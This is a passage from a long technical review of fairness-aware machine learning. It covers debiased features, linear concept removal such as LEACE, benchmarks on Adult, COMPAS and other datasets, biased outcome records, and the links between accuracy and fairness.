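The groups that the method finds need not be the ones that the law protects. Its AUC for recovering the real attribute was 0.70 for sex on Adult, 0.62 for race on COMPAS, and 0.57 for sex on a set of 452 heart patients with 279 features. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the method learned very little about the heart patients' sex, although its feature selection is meant for datasets with few people and many features.

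| Model on Adult | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness adjustment | 0.856 | 0.089 |
| Fairness constraint with the true attribute | 0.845 | 0.058 |
| Estimated attribute | 0.837 | 0.058 |

The paper describes the last gap as near zero and the improvement as about 50%, but 0.058 is only 35% less than 0.089. The accuracy of 0.837 is an average over five random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.039, so it is too uncertain to rank the method against the others.

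The equal gaps of 0.058 come from different measures. For the estimated attribute, the paper measures the distance between the estimated groups, while the other rows use the usual parity gap. With an AUC of 0.70, the estimate puts many people in the wrong group. This mixes men and women and tends to hide the difference between them, so the real gap may be larger than 0.058. An auditor would need the true attribute for at least a sample of people to measure the real gap.

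In simulations from the same paper, the penalty's effect on accuracy depended on which feature mattered most for the outcome. Stronger penalties raised the error rate from about 10% to as much as 30% when that feature revealed the hidden group, but the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25% when the feature was unrelated to the group.

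## Random forests, boosting, support vector machines and neural networks

Debiasing removes the correlation between the features and the protected attribute, which is enough to stop a linear model from recovering the attribute. Random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines and neural networks can also fit nonlinear effects and interactions, so they can recover the attribute from features that are uncorrelated with it.

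A decision tree splits people into smaller and smaller groups according to whether a feature lies above or below some value, and predicts the average outcome in each final group. A random forest averages many trees, while boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. With a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are, that boundary can curve. A neural network passes weighted sums of the features through non-linear functions, usually in several layers.

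### How a tree recovers the group

In the pay example with unequal spreads, the fair education feature R averages zero in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1.0 among immigrants and 0.6 among natives. A logistic regression of origin on R has a coefficient of zero. Yet R is more than 1.2 from zero for 23% of immigrants and only 5% of natives, so 83% of the workers that far from zero are immigrants. A tree can isolate these workers with two splits, at −1.2 and 1.2. With splits at −0.76 and 0.76, it correctly predicts origin for 62% of all workers, compared with 50% by chance.

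A model trained to predict pay will use this information, because natives earn more. From R alone, the best possible prediction is

E[Y | R] = 2R + 2.2 × (share of natives at R − share of immigrants at R)

| R | Share of natives at this value | Linear prediction | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 18% | −3.0 | −4.39 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 3.0 | 1.61 |

The linear predictions have the same average in both groups. The best possible predictions average 0.43 more for natives, which is about a tenth of the full regression's gap of 4.4. Their R² is 0.373, compared with 0.318 for the linear predictions, and all of this extra accuracy comes from guessing origin.

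Subtracting group averages from a feature with few values can reveal the group completely. Suppose half of the natives and a tenth of the immigrants have a diploma. The ones and zeros become 0.5 and −0.5 for natives, and 0.9 and −0.1 for immigrants. A tree can then sort every worker by origin with three splits, which it could not do with any splits on the original column.

The same can happen with a numerical attribute, even if debiasing hardly changes the feature. Suppose the protected attribute is age, and debiasing subtracts 0.001 from a yes-or-no column for each year above the average age. A 30-year-old and a 50-year-old who both had a zero now have values that differ by 0.02. The fair column still has a correlation of almost 1 with the original. But a tree uses only the order of the values, so it can split the former zeros at any age. Each person's exact age can now be recovered from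 a column that originally revealed very little about it.

This side effect comes from using each person's own S in the subtraction. Fair PCA and Johndrow and Lum's random tie-breaking both avoid it.

### What can stand in for coefficients

None of these models has a single coefficient per feature, so the analyst cannot check whether debiasing has changed the coefficients. One substitute is feature importance. A common way to measure it is to shuffle one column at random and record how much the error grows.

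Importance is weak evidence that a feature still has the same role. It has no sign, and correlated features can split it differently from one fitted model to the next. It also doesn't separate what a feature contributes directly from what it reveals about the protected attribute. In the example, 15% of the variance of the best possible predictions comes from guessing origin, and an importance score for education would include that part.

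He and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on fair features may still be a black box, but argue that any method for interpreting the original features works equally well for the fair ones because the two are highly correlated. The same method can be run on the fair features, but its answer may change. In the table above, predicted pay rises by about 3.3 per unit of education below the average and by only 0.7 above it, while the employer actually rewards each unit by 2 at every level of education, in both groups.

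Comparing the predictions is more informative. The analyst can plot them against each feature, separately for each group, and train a second flexible model to predict S from the first model's predictions.

### He and colleagues' benchmark

The broadest test of fair features in non-linear models is still the 2019 benchmark by He and colleagues. They trained logistic regression, AdaBoost (an early boosting method), NuSVM (a support vector machine), a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) on the German credit, COMPAS and Adult data. For each model, they varied the fairness setting λ from 0 (complete debiasing) to 1 (the original features). They tested on a held-out 20% of the Adult and COMPAS data, and on 30% of the German data in each of five random splits.

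The comparison methods were two by Zafar and colleagues and a neural network by Jaiswal and colleagues (2018). One of the Zafar methods limits covariance with S, and the other limits differences in error rates. Jaiswal's method trains the network to predict the outcome while separating out other information, including the protected attribute.

The benchmark plots accuracy against three measures of unfairness: the correlation between predictions and S, the difference in the groups' rates of positive predictions at a cut-off of 50%, and how accurately another model can predict S from the first model's predictions. For the last measure, He and colleagues tried a neural network and a random forest and used the more accurate result. They report that fair features gave higher accuracy than the competing methods at the same level of fairness. No model was best everywhere. On Adult, AdaBoost came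 closer to perfect fairness than logistic regression.

Their table for complete debiasing is less favourable. It adds four earlier neural-network methods: those of Li and colleagues (2014), Xie and colleagues (2017) and Moyer and colleagues (2018), and the variational fair autoencoder, or VFAE (2015).

| Method | German: accuracy | German: guess of S | Adult: accuracy | Adult: guess of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
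| Always guessing the larger class | 71% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| Li | 74% | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| VFAE | 73% | 70% | 81% | 67% |
| Xie | 74% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| Moyer | 74% | 60% | 79% | 69% |
| Jaiswal | 78% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| Logistic regression on fair features | 74% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| NuSVM on fair features | 75% | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| AdaBoost on fair features | 75% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| Random forest on fair features | 75% | 80% | 85% | 72% |
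| Multilayer perceptron on fair features | 75% | 80% | 85% | 67% |

Jaiswal's method has the highest accuracy on the German data and is within one percentage point of the best on Adult. However, each German test set has only 300 people, so a difference of one point corresponds to three people.

On Adult, S could be guessed correctly 73% of the time from the NuSVM's predictions and 72% of the time from the random forest's, compared with 67% for always guessing the larger group. So two of the five models revealed S even though every feature had zero correlation with it in the training data. This may be partly because most of Adult's columns are yes-or-no, and subtraction can encode S in such columns. The multilayer perceptron was just as accurate without measurably revealing S, so high accuracy did not require recovering it.

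The German column shows almost nothing about fairness. When 80% of people belong to one group, guessing the smaller group improves accuracy only for predictions that are at least four times as likely in that group as in the larger one. He and colleagues also make this point, using Bayes' rule. In the pay example, the different spreads allow 62% correct guesses instead of 50% when the groups are equally large, but only 82% instead of 80% when natives make up 80% of workers. The AUC for guessing origin from the distance between R and zero is 0.66 in both cases, because AUC does not depend on group sizes. COMPAS is more informative, since its larger group makes up only 51%. In that dataset, S became clearly easier to guess as the models became more accurate.

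The comparison with the neural-network methods is also uneven. For those methods, S is guessed from a learned representation with many dimensions, while for the fair-feature models it is guessed from a single predicted probability, which can carry much less information. Guessing S from the fair features themselves would make the comparison more even.

It is also unclear which attributes the table covers. According to the text, they are sex for the German data and age for Adult. But the baselines fit age for the German data, where about 81% of borrowers are over 25 and only 69% are men, and sex for Adult, where about 67% of people are men. The descriptions may therefore be swapped.

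### Boosted trees and crowd lending

Fu, Huang and Singh (2020), in *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, tested debiased inputs on loans from Prosper, an American website where many small investors jointly fund a borrower. They had repayment records for 19,529 loans made between March 2007 and October 2008 and trained XGBoost to predict which borrowers would repay.

Prosper's data do not include sex or race, so Fu and colleagues compared borrowers in occupations where more than 75% of workers are women with those in occupations where fewer than 25% are. They also compared borrowers from places with high and low shares of Black residents. The first comparison had 4,794 loans and the second had 7,716. They used 60% of the loans for training.

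They made each feature independent of the group, with separate procedures for continuous, categorical, ordered and censored features. This goes further than removing correlation and sometimes adds random noise.

| | Original inputs | Debiased inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, mostly female occupations | 60.1% | 69.1% |
| Approved, mostly male occupations | 75.1% | 69.3% |
| Approved, mostly Black places | 69.6% | 67.1% |
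| Approved, other places | 59.7% | 67.0% |

Averaged over 500 repetitions, the AUC fell by 2.12% in the gender comparison, from 0.717 to 0.702, and by 0.5% in the race comparison, from 0.715 to 0.711. These percentages look small partly because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. As a share of the AUC above 0.5, the loss is about 7% for gender and 2% for race.

Debiasing did not significantly change the models' gains in investment returns. The gains were 4.24% higher after debiasing for gender and 0.78% higher after debiasing for race, but the standard deviations across repetitions were 8.27% and 3.82%, respectively.

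Fu and colleagues attribute the small loss to weak correlations. Debiasing discards little information if the group has little relation to the other features, and the discarded information would not have helped much if the group has little relation to repayment. They expect a larger loss where both relationships are strong. The loss was also small because the original model already excluded occupation and location, the columns from which they had inferred the groups.

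Their proof that the predictions are independent of the group has a gap. It requires the adjusted features to be jointly independent of the group, but the method as they describe it adjusts each feature separately, like Feldman and colleagues' repair. A tree could therefore still separate the groups using combinations of features. This doesn't seem to have caused a large disparity in the Prosper data. Among borrowers who defaulted, the model would have approved 55% of those in mostly female occupations and 50% of those in mostly male ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

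### Learned features from images and text

Models for images and text usually start from an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from each image or passage. The individual numbers may have no clear meaning, so there are no familiar features whose coefficients one could compare. Embeddings can still contain information about protected attributes. Chest X-ray embeddings, for example, contain information about a patient's race, which doctors cannot see in the images.

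Rügamer and colleagues subtracted the part of a set of chest X-ray embeddings that sex, age and race predict linearly. A logistic regression on these embeddings predicted whether a patient had fluid around the lungs, and a second regression tested how the predicted probabilities depended on the protected attributes:

| | Sex (male) | Age | Race (Black) | Race (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.064 | 2.237 | −0.483 | −0.050 |
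| After subtraction | 0.014 | 0.453 | −0.117 | −0.015 |
| With constrained probabilities | 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.001 | −0.000 |

Subtraction left about a fifth of the dependence on age and a quarter of the dependence on being Black, both statistically significant. The logistic curve alone brought part of the dependence back. The paper's own method, which constrains the probabilities instead of the features, removed nearly all of the dependence and raised the AUC by 0.02.

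They also trained a neural network to classify the sex of people in face photographs, then fitted a new final regression on the features from its second-to-last layer, with the same constraint for age and race. The AUC fell from 0.831 to 0.826. The coefficients of age and race became statistically indistinguishable from zero; the one for Indian faces had been −0.620. In a test on film descriptions, correcting the embeddings for the gender of the protagonist and director raised the error in predicting the number of reviews by 1%.

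A correction inside the network can even improve accuracy if the attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. In one experiment, every handwritten 0 in the training images was red and every 9 was green or blue, while the test images contained no red. A network without the correction relied on the colour and classified little more than half of the test images correctly. Removing the colour red from the first layer's outputs during training improved test accuracy.

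These checks look only for linear effects of the attributes on the log-odds, so they could miss other kinds of dependence.

### Linear concept removal and retraining

Subtraction requires the protected attribute of every new person. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs it only in training. It applies the same transformation to everyone:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − x̄)

Here x is a person's embedding and x̄ is the average embedding. W rescales the embedding so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the directions correlated with S, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all such transformations that remove the correlation with S, this one changes the embeddings least on average. If S is known for each person, an even smaller change is possible. The smallest one gives the regression residual, so the fair feature is the version of LEACE for known attributes.

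LEACE guarantees that no linear model can predict the group better than a constant can under any convex loss, such as squared error. This is because, with a convex loss, replacing each person's embedding with their group's average cannot increase a linear model's expected loss. If the group averages are equal, the model then makes the same prediction for everyone, so the original model was no better than a constant.

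The guarantee doesn't cover every use of a linear score. In the pay example with unequal spreads, R meets the condition, but a single cut-off at 0.76 still predicts origin correctly for 56% of workers.

*LEACE* reports a test in which a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. The gap in the table is the typical difference, across professions, between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier predicts correctly.

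| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender removed | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender removed, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the final linear layer gained 0.8 points of accuracy but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The guarantee still held, because it requires women and men to have equal average embeddings only overall, not within each profession. The refitted classifier could use the differences that remained within professions.

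*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, a method designed to lose less accuracy. SPLICE also removes the linear information about S, but keeps the covariance between the embeddings and the outcome. In experiments on the biographies and on toxic comments in several languages, it tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the outcome and the attribute were strongly correlated.

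The same work proves that this advantage disappears when the analyst retrains the final linear layer without a penalty. Any two methods that remove the same directions then give identical predictions. In the pay example, education and the postcode score have the same covariance with origin, so only their difference can remain. LEACE turns the two features into +0.5 and −0.5 times this difference, and SPLICE into about 4.1 and 3.1 times. Least squares adjusts the coefficients to offset these different multiples, so after either method the regression predicts pay as education minus the postcode score, with an R² of 0.076. With a ridge penalty the predictions would differ, because the penalty shrinks the coefficients of features on a smaller scale more.

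### What neural networks find after linear removal

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models. They used 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with one attribute as the task and the other as sensitive. On new images, linear models predicted the sensitive attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. A downstream model may use the information that a network can recover if the attribute helps to predict the outcome, but it won't necessarily use all of it.

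Their medical test was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | Removal within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
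| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The linear model lost much more accuracy than the neural network because LEACE restricts only linear models. A small loss in a flexible model can therefore mean that the debiasing hardly affected it. This may partly explain the accuracy of He and colleagues' random forest and NuSVM on Adult, since their predictions revealed S.

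The diagnosis and the tube are strongly associated. If a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for patients without one, whether or not they have a tube, it will average 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the others. Making these two averages equal requires scoring patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube. After LEACE, the linear model was worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube.

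He, Li and colleagues therefore remove only the differences between patients who share a diagnosis (last column of the table). This recovers about three quarters of the linear model's loss without making the tube noticeably easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. On the photographs, where most associations were weak, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

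The ordinary subtraction that produces fair features made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings. The amount subtracted for a tube includes much of the average difference between sick and healthy patients, so subtracting it separates the embeddings of sick patients with a tube from those of sick patients without one.

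Linear removal is not enough to protect an attribute from neural networks. Tan, Yeom and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models*, design the features for a particular family of models and guarantee fairness for every function in that family, but the protection may not extend to other models. *LEACE* notes that removal methods fitted with one kernel have generalised poorly to others. It also conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, it is computationally intractable to hide an attribute from every non-linear model without destroying the rest of the data.

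## Why the loss differs between datasets, and when fairness costs nothing

The loss from debiasing a linear regression equals the R² of the protected attribute alone, so it is zero only when the groups have equal average outcomes. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises a similar result by Menon and Williamson for yes-or-no predictions: a classifier can be both perfectly fair and as accurate as possible only if the outcome is independent of the attribute.

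Both results measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are biased, debiasing can bring the predictions closer to the true outcomes.

### When the records are wrong

Suppose natives and immigrants in the pay example have the same average education, but the records leave out schooling abroad, and this lowers every immigrant's recorded education by 1.2. Suppose also that the extra pay natives get over immigrants with the same recorded education is favouritism. Fair pay would then be 2U plus the noise, and the whole gap of 4.4 in average pay would be bias.

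| Regression, fitted to recorded pay | R² for recorded pay | R² for fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | −0.64 |
| Attribute-blind | 0.805 | −0.03 |
| Fair-feature | 0.305 | 0.72 |

A negative R² means the predictions are less accurate than predicting the average for everyone. The ranking of the three regressions reverses between the two columns, although the models are the same.

Usually only part of a recorded gap is bias. The full regression reproduces the whole gap, so its extra error comes from the biased part, while the fair-feature regression removes the whole gap, so its extra error comes from the real part. The fair-feature regression therefore fits the true outcome better than the full regression whenever more than half of the recorded gap is bias. It did slightly worse in the earlier case where fair pay was 2X plus the noise, because 2.4 of the recorded gap of 4.4 was real.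 The attribute-blind regression predicts a smaller gap than the full regression, and the fair-feature regression beats it only if at least 61% of the recorded gap is bias.

### Experiments and theory with known bias

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, object that researchers blame biased outcomes for unfair models and then measure accuracy against the same biased outcomes. They simulated data in which the true outcome was independent of the protected attribute and added bias to the recorded outcome. They also used the COMPAS data, treating recorded reoffending as the truth and resampling so that both groups reoffended at the same rate. Fair classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores than an ordinary classifier on the biased outcomes, but they had higher scores on the true outcomes, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

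Without the resampling, the groups' true rates differed. In that case, fairness lowered accuracy when the added bias was small and raised it when the bias was large, much as in the pay example.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness requirement can recover the best possible rule exactly from biased records. This requirement, equal opportunity, means approving the same share of the recorded successes in each group. In their model, the records are accurate for the advantaged group, but they leave out some people in the disadvantaged group or list some of its successes as failures. The best possible rule approves the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in both.

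Suppose that a fifth of applicants are immigrants, and that the best rule approves half of each group and is wrong for 10% of people. The records list 60% of successful immigrants as failures. Judged by these records, rejecting every immigrant is right for 80% of immigrants, while the best rule is right for only 66%. Judged by the true outcomes, rejecting every immigrant is right for 50% and the best rule for 90%. Without a fairness constraint, a model that maximises accuracy on the records would reject all immigrants. Under equal opportunity, it could do so only by also rejecting all successful natives, which would cause many errors because the records for natives are accurate.

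The general condition for ruling out this failure is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀) > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best rule's error rate, and ν is the share of the group's successes recorded as failures. β₁ and β₀ are the shares of the group's successes and failures that remain in the data. The left side is 0.584 in the example. A similar condition rules out approving everyone. Both conditions hold for any amount of bias if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below one third.

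Debiased features aim at demographic parity instead, and Blum and Stangl report that parity does not recover the best rule. Their counterexample uses data with people missing. For example, the best rule might make no errors and approve half of each group. If half of the successful immigrants are missing from the data, that rule approves only a third of the immigrants who remain, and parity would force it to approve more.

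But if the records include everyone and only mislabel some people, the best rule still approves equal shares and satisfies parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions for recovery under parity. With mislabelling alone, they reduce to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

In the example this is 0.8 > 0.216, so parity also recovers the best rule.

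When Wick and colleagues removed successful members of the protected group from their simulated training data, two fair classifiers overcompensated and favoured that group. A third classifier, which enforced parity on a representative set of people without recorded outcomes, did not. An analyst who makes fair features can take the same precaution by estimating the group averages from a representative sample. But the remedy has to match the kind of bias. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) re-examined these experiments in *How to be fair?* and found that reweighting the training cases corrects for missing people but not for biased outcomes.

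### Can anyone check the gain?

These results depend on an assumption about true outcomes that no one can confirm from the records alone. In the pay example, the recorded data are identical whether the gap of 4.4 is all bias, all real or a mixture. If it is all real, debiasing only makes the predictions less accurate. Wick and colleagues accept that their conclusions don't hold if their assumption is false, and leave the user to judge whether it is true. Blum and Stangl argue that equal success rates are realistic in some settings, such as when two groups commit a crime about equally often but the police arrest one group far more.

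Modelling the bias explicitly doesn't remove the difficulty. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify how the outcomes became biased and trains a neural network to predict the unbiased ones. The user must know the probability of each kind of error or estimate it from a sample with both biased and true outcomes. If the method has to learn these probabilities together with the network, there is more than one best solution, and some of them may be biased.

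A few datasets contain both kinds of outcome. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) trained ten fairness methods on people's guesses of the results that 856 school students later achieved. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against other guesses, but more accurate when measured against the students' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is evidence that biased outcomes can reverse a comparison, but it comes from one small dataset with five random splits. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual results may also contain some bias.

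### The "price of fairness"

An early attempt to compare the loss across datasets took the recorded outcomes as the truth. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, defined the price of fairness as a ratio of squared errors:

price(α) = (smallest error with at most α times the original unfairness) / (smallest error with no limit on unfairness)

A price of 1 means that fairness does not increase the squared error, and a price of 1.2 means that it increases the error by 20%. The unfairness measures compare predictions for pairs of people who come from different groups but have similar outcomes, so they differ from demographic parity. The individual version counts every difference within a pair, while the group version lets differences in opposite directions cancel.

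| Dataset | People or communities | Regression | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | logistic | gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | linear | race |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | logistic | race |
| Default (credit cards) | 30,000 | logistic | gender |
| Law School | 27,478 | logistic | gender |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | linear | gender |

As the models became fairer, the increase in error stayed small for COMPAS and Sentencing but grew steadily for Communities and Crime and for Law School. In COMPAS and Default, much of the individual unfairness could be removed with almost no increase in error, but reducing it beyond a certain point raised the error sharply. Fitting a separate model for each group barely helped in most cases, partly because the separate models overfitted.

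These prices are hard to compare because they depend on how well the original regression fits. Predicting the mean outcome for everyone satisfies all of Berk and colleagues' fairness measures, and its mean squared error is the variance of the outcome. On the training data, the price therefore cannot exceed 1 / (1 − R²). A regression with an R² of 0.1 has a maximum price of 1.11, while one with an R² of 0.881 could reach 8.4. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models fit some of their datasets poorly, so a low price may reflect a weak baseline. In the Sentencing dataset, the outcome is a judge's decision, which may be biased.

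### Property taxes: accuracy and fairness together

Berk and colleagues wrote that fairness always reduces accuracy. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found the opposite in American property taxes. Local officials estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion to the estimate. Fairness here means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay the same share of their home's market value in tax. But officials tend to overestimate the value of cheap homes and underestimate the value of expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much.

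The study covers 26 million sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2023, in 2,844 of 3,007 counties, and treats the sale price as the true value. By one measure, 98% of counties overtaxed cheaper homes. In each of two experiments, Smith and colleagues trained models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year.

| | More facts about each home | Census data on the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
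| Model | lasso | random forest |
| Baseline | three facts about the home and the time of sale | official estimate and the time of sale |
| Counties | 2,059 | 1,619 |
| Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | 908 | 238 |
| Both improved | 907 | 229 |
| One improved, the other worsened | 1 | 9 |

The Census experiment is more relevant to policy because its baseline includes the existing official estimates. Both measures improved in 229 counties, which are 96% of the counties with significant changes but only 14% of those tested.

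Accuracy and fairness improved together because inaccuracy and unfairness have the same source. A model with little information predicts values close to the average, which is too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. For a least-squares model of the logarithm of price, the link between accuracy and fairness is exact in the training data. When one home is worth 1% more than another, its estimate is higher by about R² × 1% on average. With an R² of 0.6, a home worth 10% more gets an estimate only about 6% higher, so its owner pays a lower rate of tax. With an R² of 0.8, the estimate is about 8% higher. The lasso and random forests don't follow this rule exactly, but the rule makes a result like 907 out of 908 much less surprising.

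Improvements in accuracy from other sources can make the property tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Appeals correct overestimates of expensive homes but leave those of cheap homes in place. Smith and colleagues also warn that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy may be more common where officials already use good models, but in a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation.

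The study doesn't show that a model can reach demographic parity without losing accuracy. On average, the Census data lowered estimates in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents are Black, which reduced the tax there, and raised estimates elsewhere. Parity would require the same average estimate in both groups of neighbourhoods, whatever the homes were worth. If estimates were already lower in the neighbourhoods with more Black residents, the more accurate model made the tax fairer but was further from parity.

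### An accounting identity for unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a general link between accuracy and fairness for yes-or-no outcomes. It applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the average covariance between outcome and group among people with the same score. Imbalance is the average covariance between score and group among people with the same outcome. In an example about promotions, with natives coded as 1 and immigrants as 0, the identity is

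miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (share of natives among the promoted − share of natives among the others)

Because the last factor depends only on the records, a more accurate score always reduces the total, and a fairness method that lowers accuracy always increases it.

The proof splits the total covariance between promotion and group into the miscalibration and the covariance between score and group. It then splits the covariance between score and group into the imbalance and a part that comes from the groups' different promotion rates. For a calibrated score, that part equals the variance of the score times the difference in shares. The total covariance equals the variance of the outcome times the same difference. Subtracting that part from the total covariance gives the identity, because the mean squared error of a calibrated score is the variance of the outcome minus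 the variance of the score.

In the promotion example from the logistic regression section, natives make up 70.4% of the promoted and 29.6% of the others:

| | Full regression | Fair-feature regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average predictions | 40.8 points | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.185 | 0.226 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.102 |
| Imbalance | 0.075 | −0.010 |
| Total unfairness | 0.075 | 0.092 |

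Debiasing eliminates the gap in average predictions but increases total unfairness by 23%. Under weak parity, the score has no covariance with the group, so miscalibration must equal the covariance between promotion and group, 0.102, however accurate the score is. Elzayn and Goldin count this as unfair because natives and immigrants with the same score have different promotion rates. If those rates reflect favouritism, one could instead see the difference as the correction the employer wanted. They acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness from mismeasured outcomes.

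The total also has a sign, so unfairness in one direction can offset unfairness in the other, as the −0.010 does here. Two large violations in opposite directions can therefore add up to a small total.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets after recalibrating every score. Across four types of model and varying numbers of features, total unfairness in COMPAS closely followed the mean squared error, as the identity implies. They also applied existing fairness methods. These tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they raised the total.

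For numerical outcomes such as pay, the link is weaker. Total unfairness depends on whether the average prediction error varies with the outcome in the same way as each group's share. A more accurate model can leave the total unchanged or increase it, but the total cannot exceed a limit proportional to the root mean squared error. An imperfect score can also have no unfairness of either kind. For example, suppose a score shows only whether pay is in the upper or lower half, and the share of natives is 90% throughout the upper half and 10% throughout the lower half. Once the score is known, a worker's group gives no further information about pay, and workers with the same pay always have the same score.

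### Why a reported loss can be small

A loss may be small because the attribute has little relation to the outcome, which is partly how Fu and colleagues explain their crowd-lending result. But the loss of R² can be small even when outcomes differ noticeably between groups. If 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group repay their loans, group membership accounts for only 1% of the variance, so a linear regression would lose 0.01 of R² by removing the gap of ten percentage points.

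The baseline may also have had little accuracy to lose. An attribute-blind regression with an R² of 0.05 can lose at most 0.05 on its training data, even if S alone would account for half of the variance. A valid comparison therefore also requires the R² of the full regression, or at least that of S alone.

Debiasing can remove all of a model's predictive power without changing its classification accuracy. Suppose an employer promotes 30% of natives and 10% of immigrants, and the two groups are the same size. A model that predicts these rates and a debiased model that predicts 20% for everyone both classify every worker as "not promoted", so both are right 80% of the time. But debiasing raises the mean squared error from 0.15 to 0.16 and lowers R² from 0.0625 to zero.

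On census data about public health coverage, Defrance and colleagues benchmarked a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group. With two groups, its accuracy was about the same as the unadjusted model's 78.8%, but its AUC was 69.5%, compared with the unadjusted model's 81.2%. The method is designed to produce yes-or-no decisions, so it loses much of the ranking that a lender or doctor might want to use.

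Chance can also make a loss of accuracy look small, or even look like a gain. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) ran nine experiments with random forests and three debiasing methods, each repeated on 100 different train-test splits. The changes in fairness varied widely between splits, and some debiased models were less fair than the originals. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached the intended level of fairness. A difference of a percentage point on a single split is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by debiasing.
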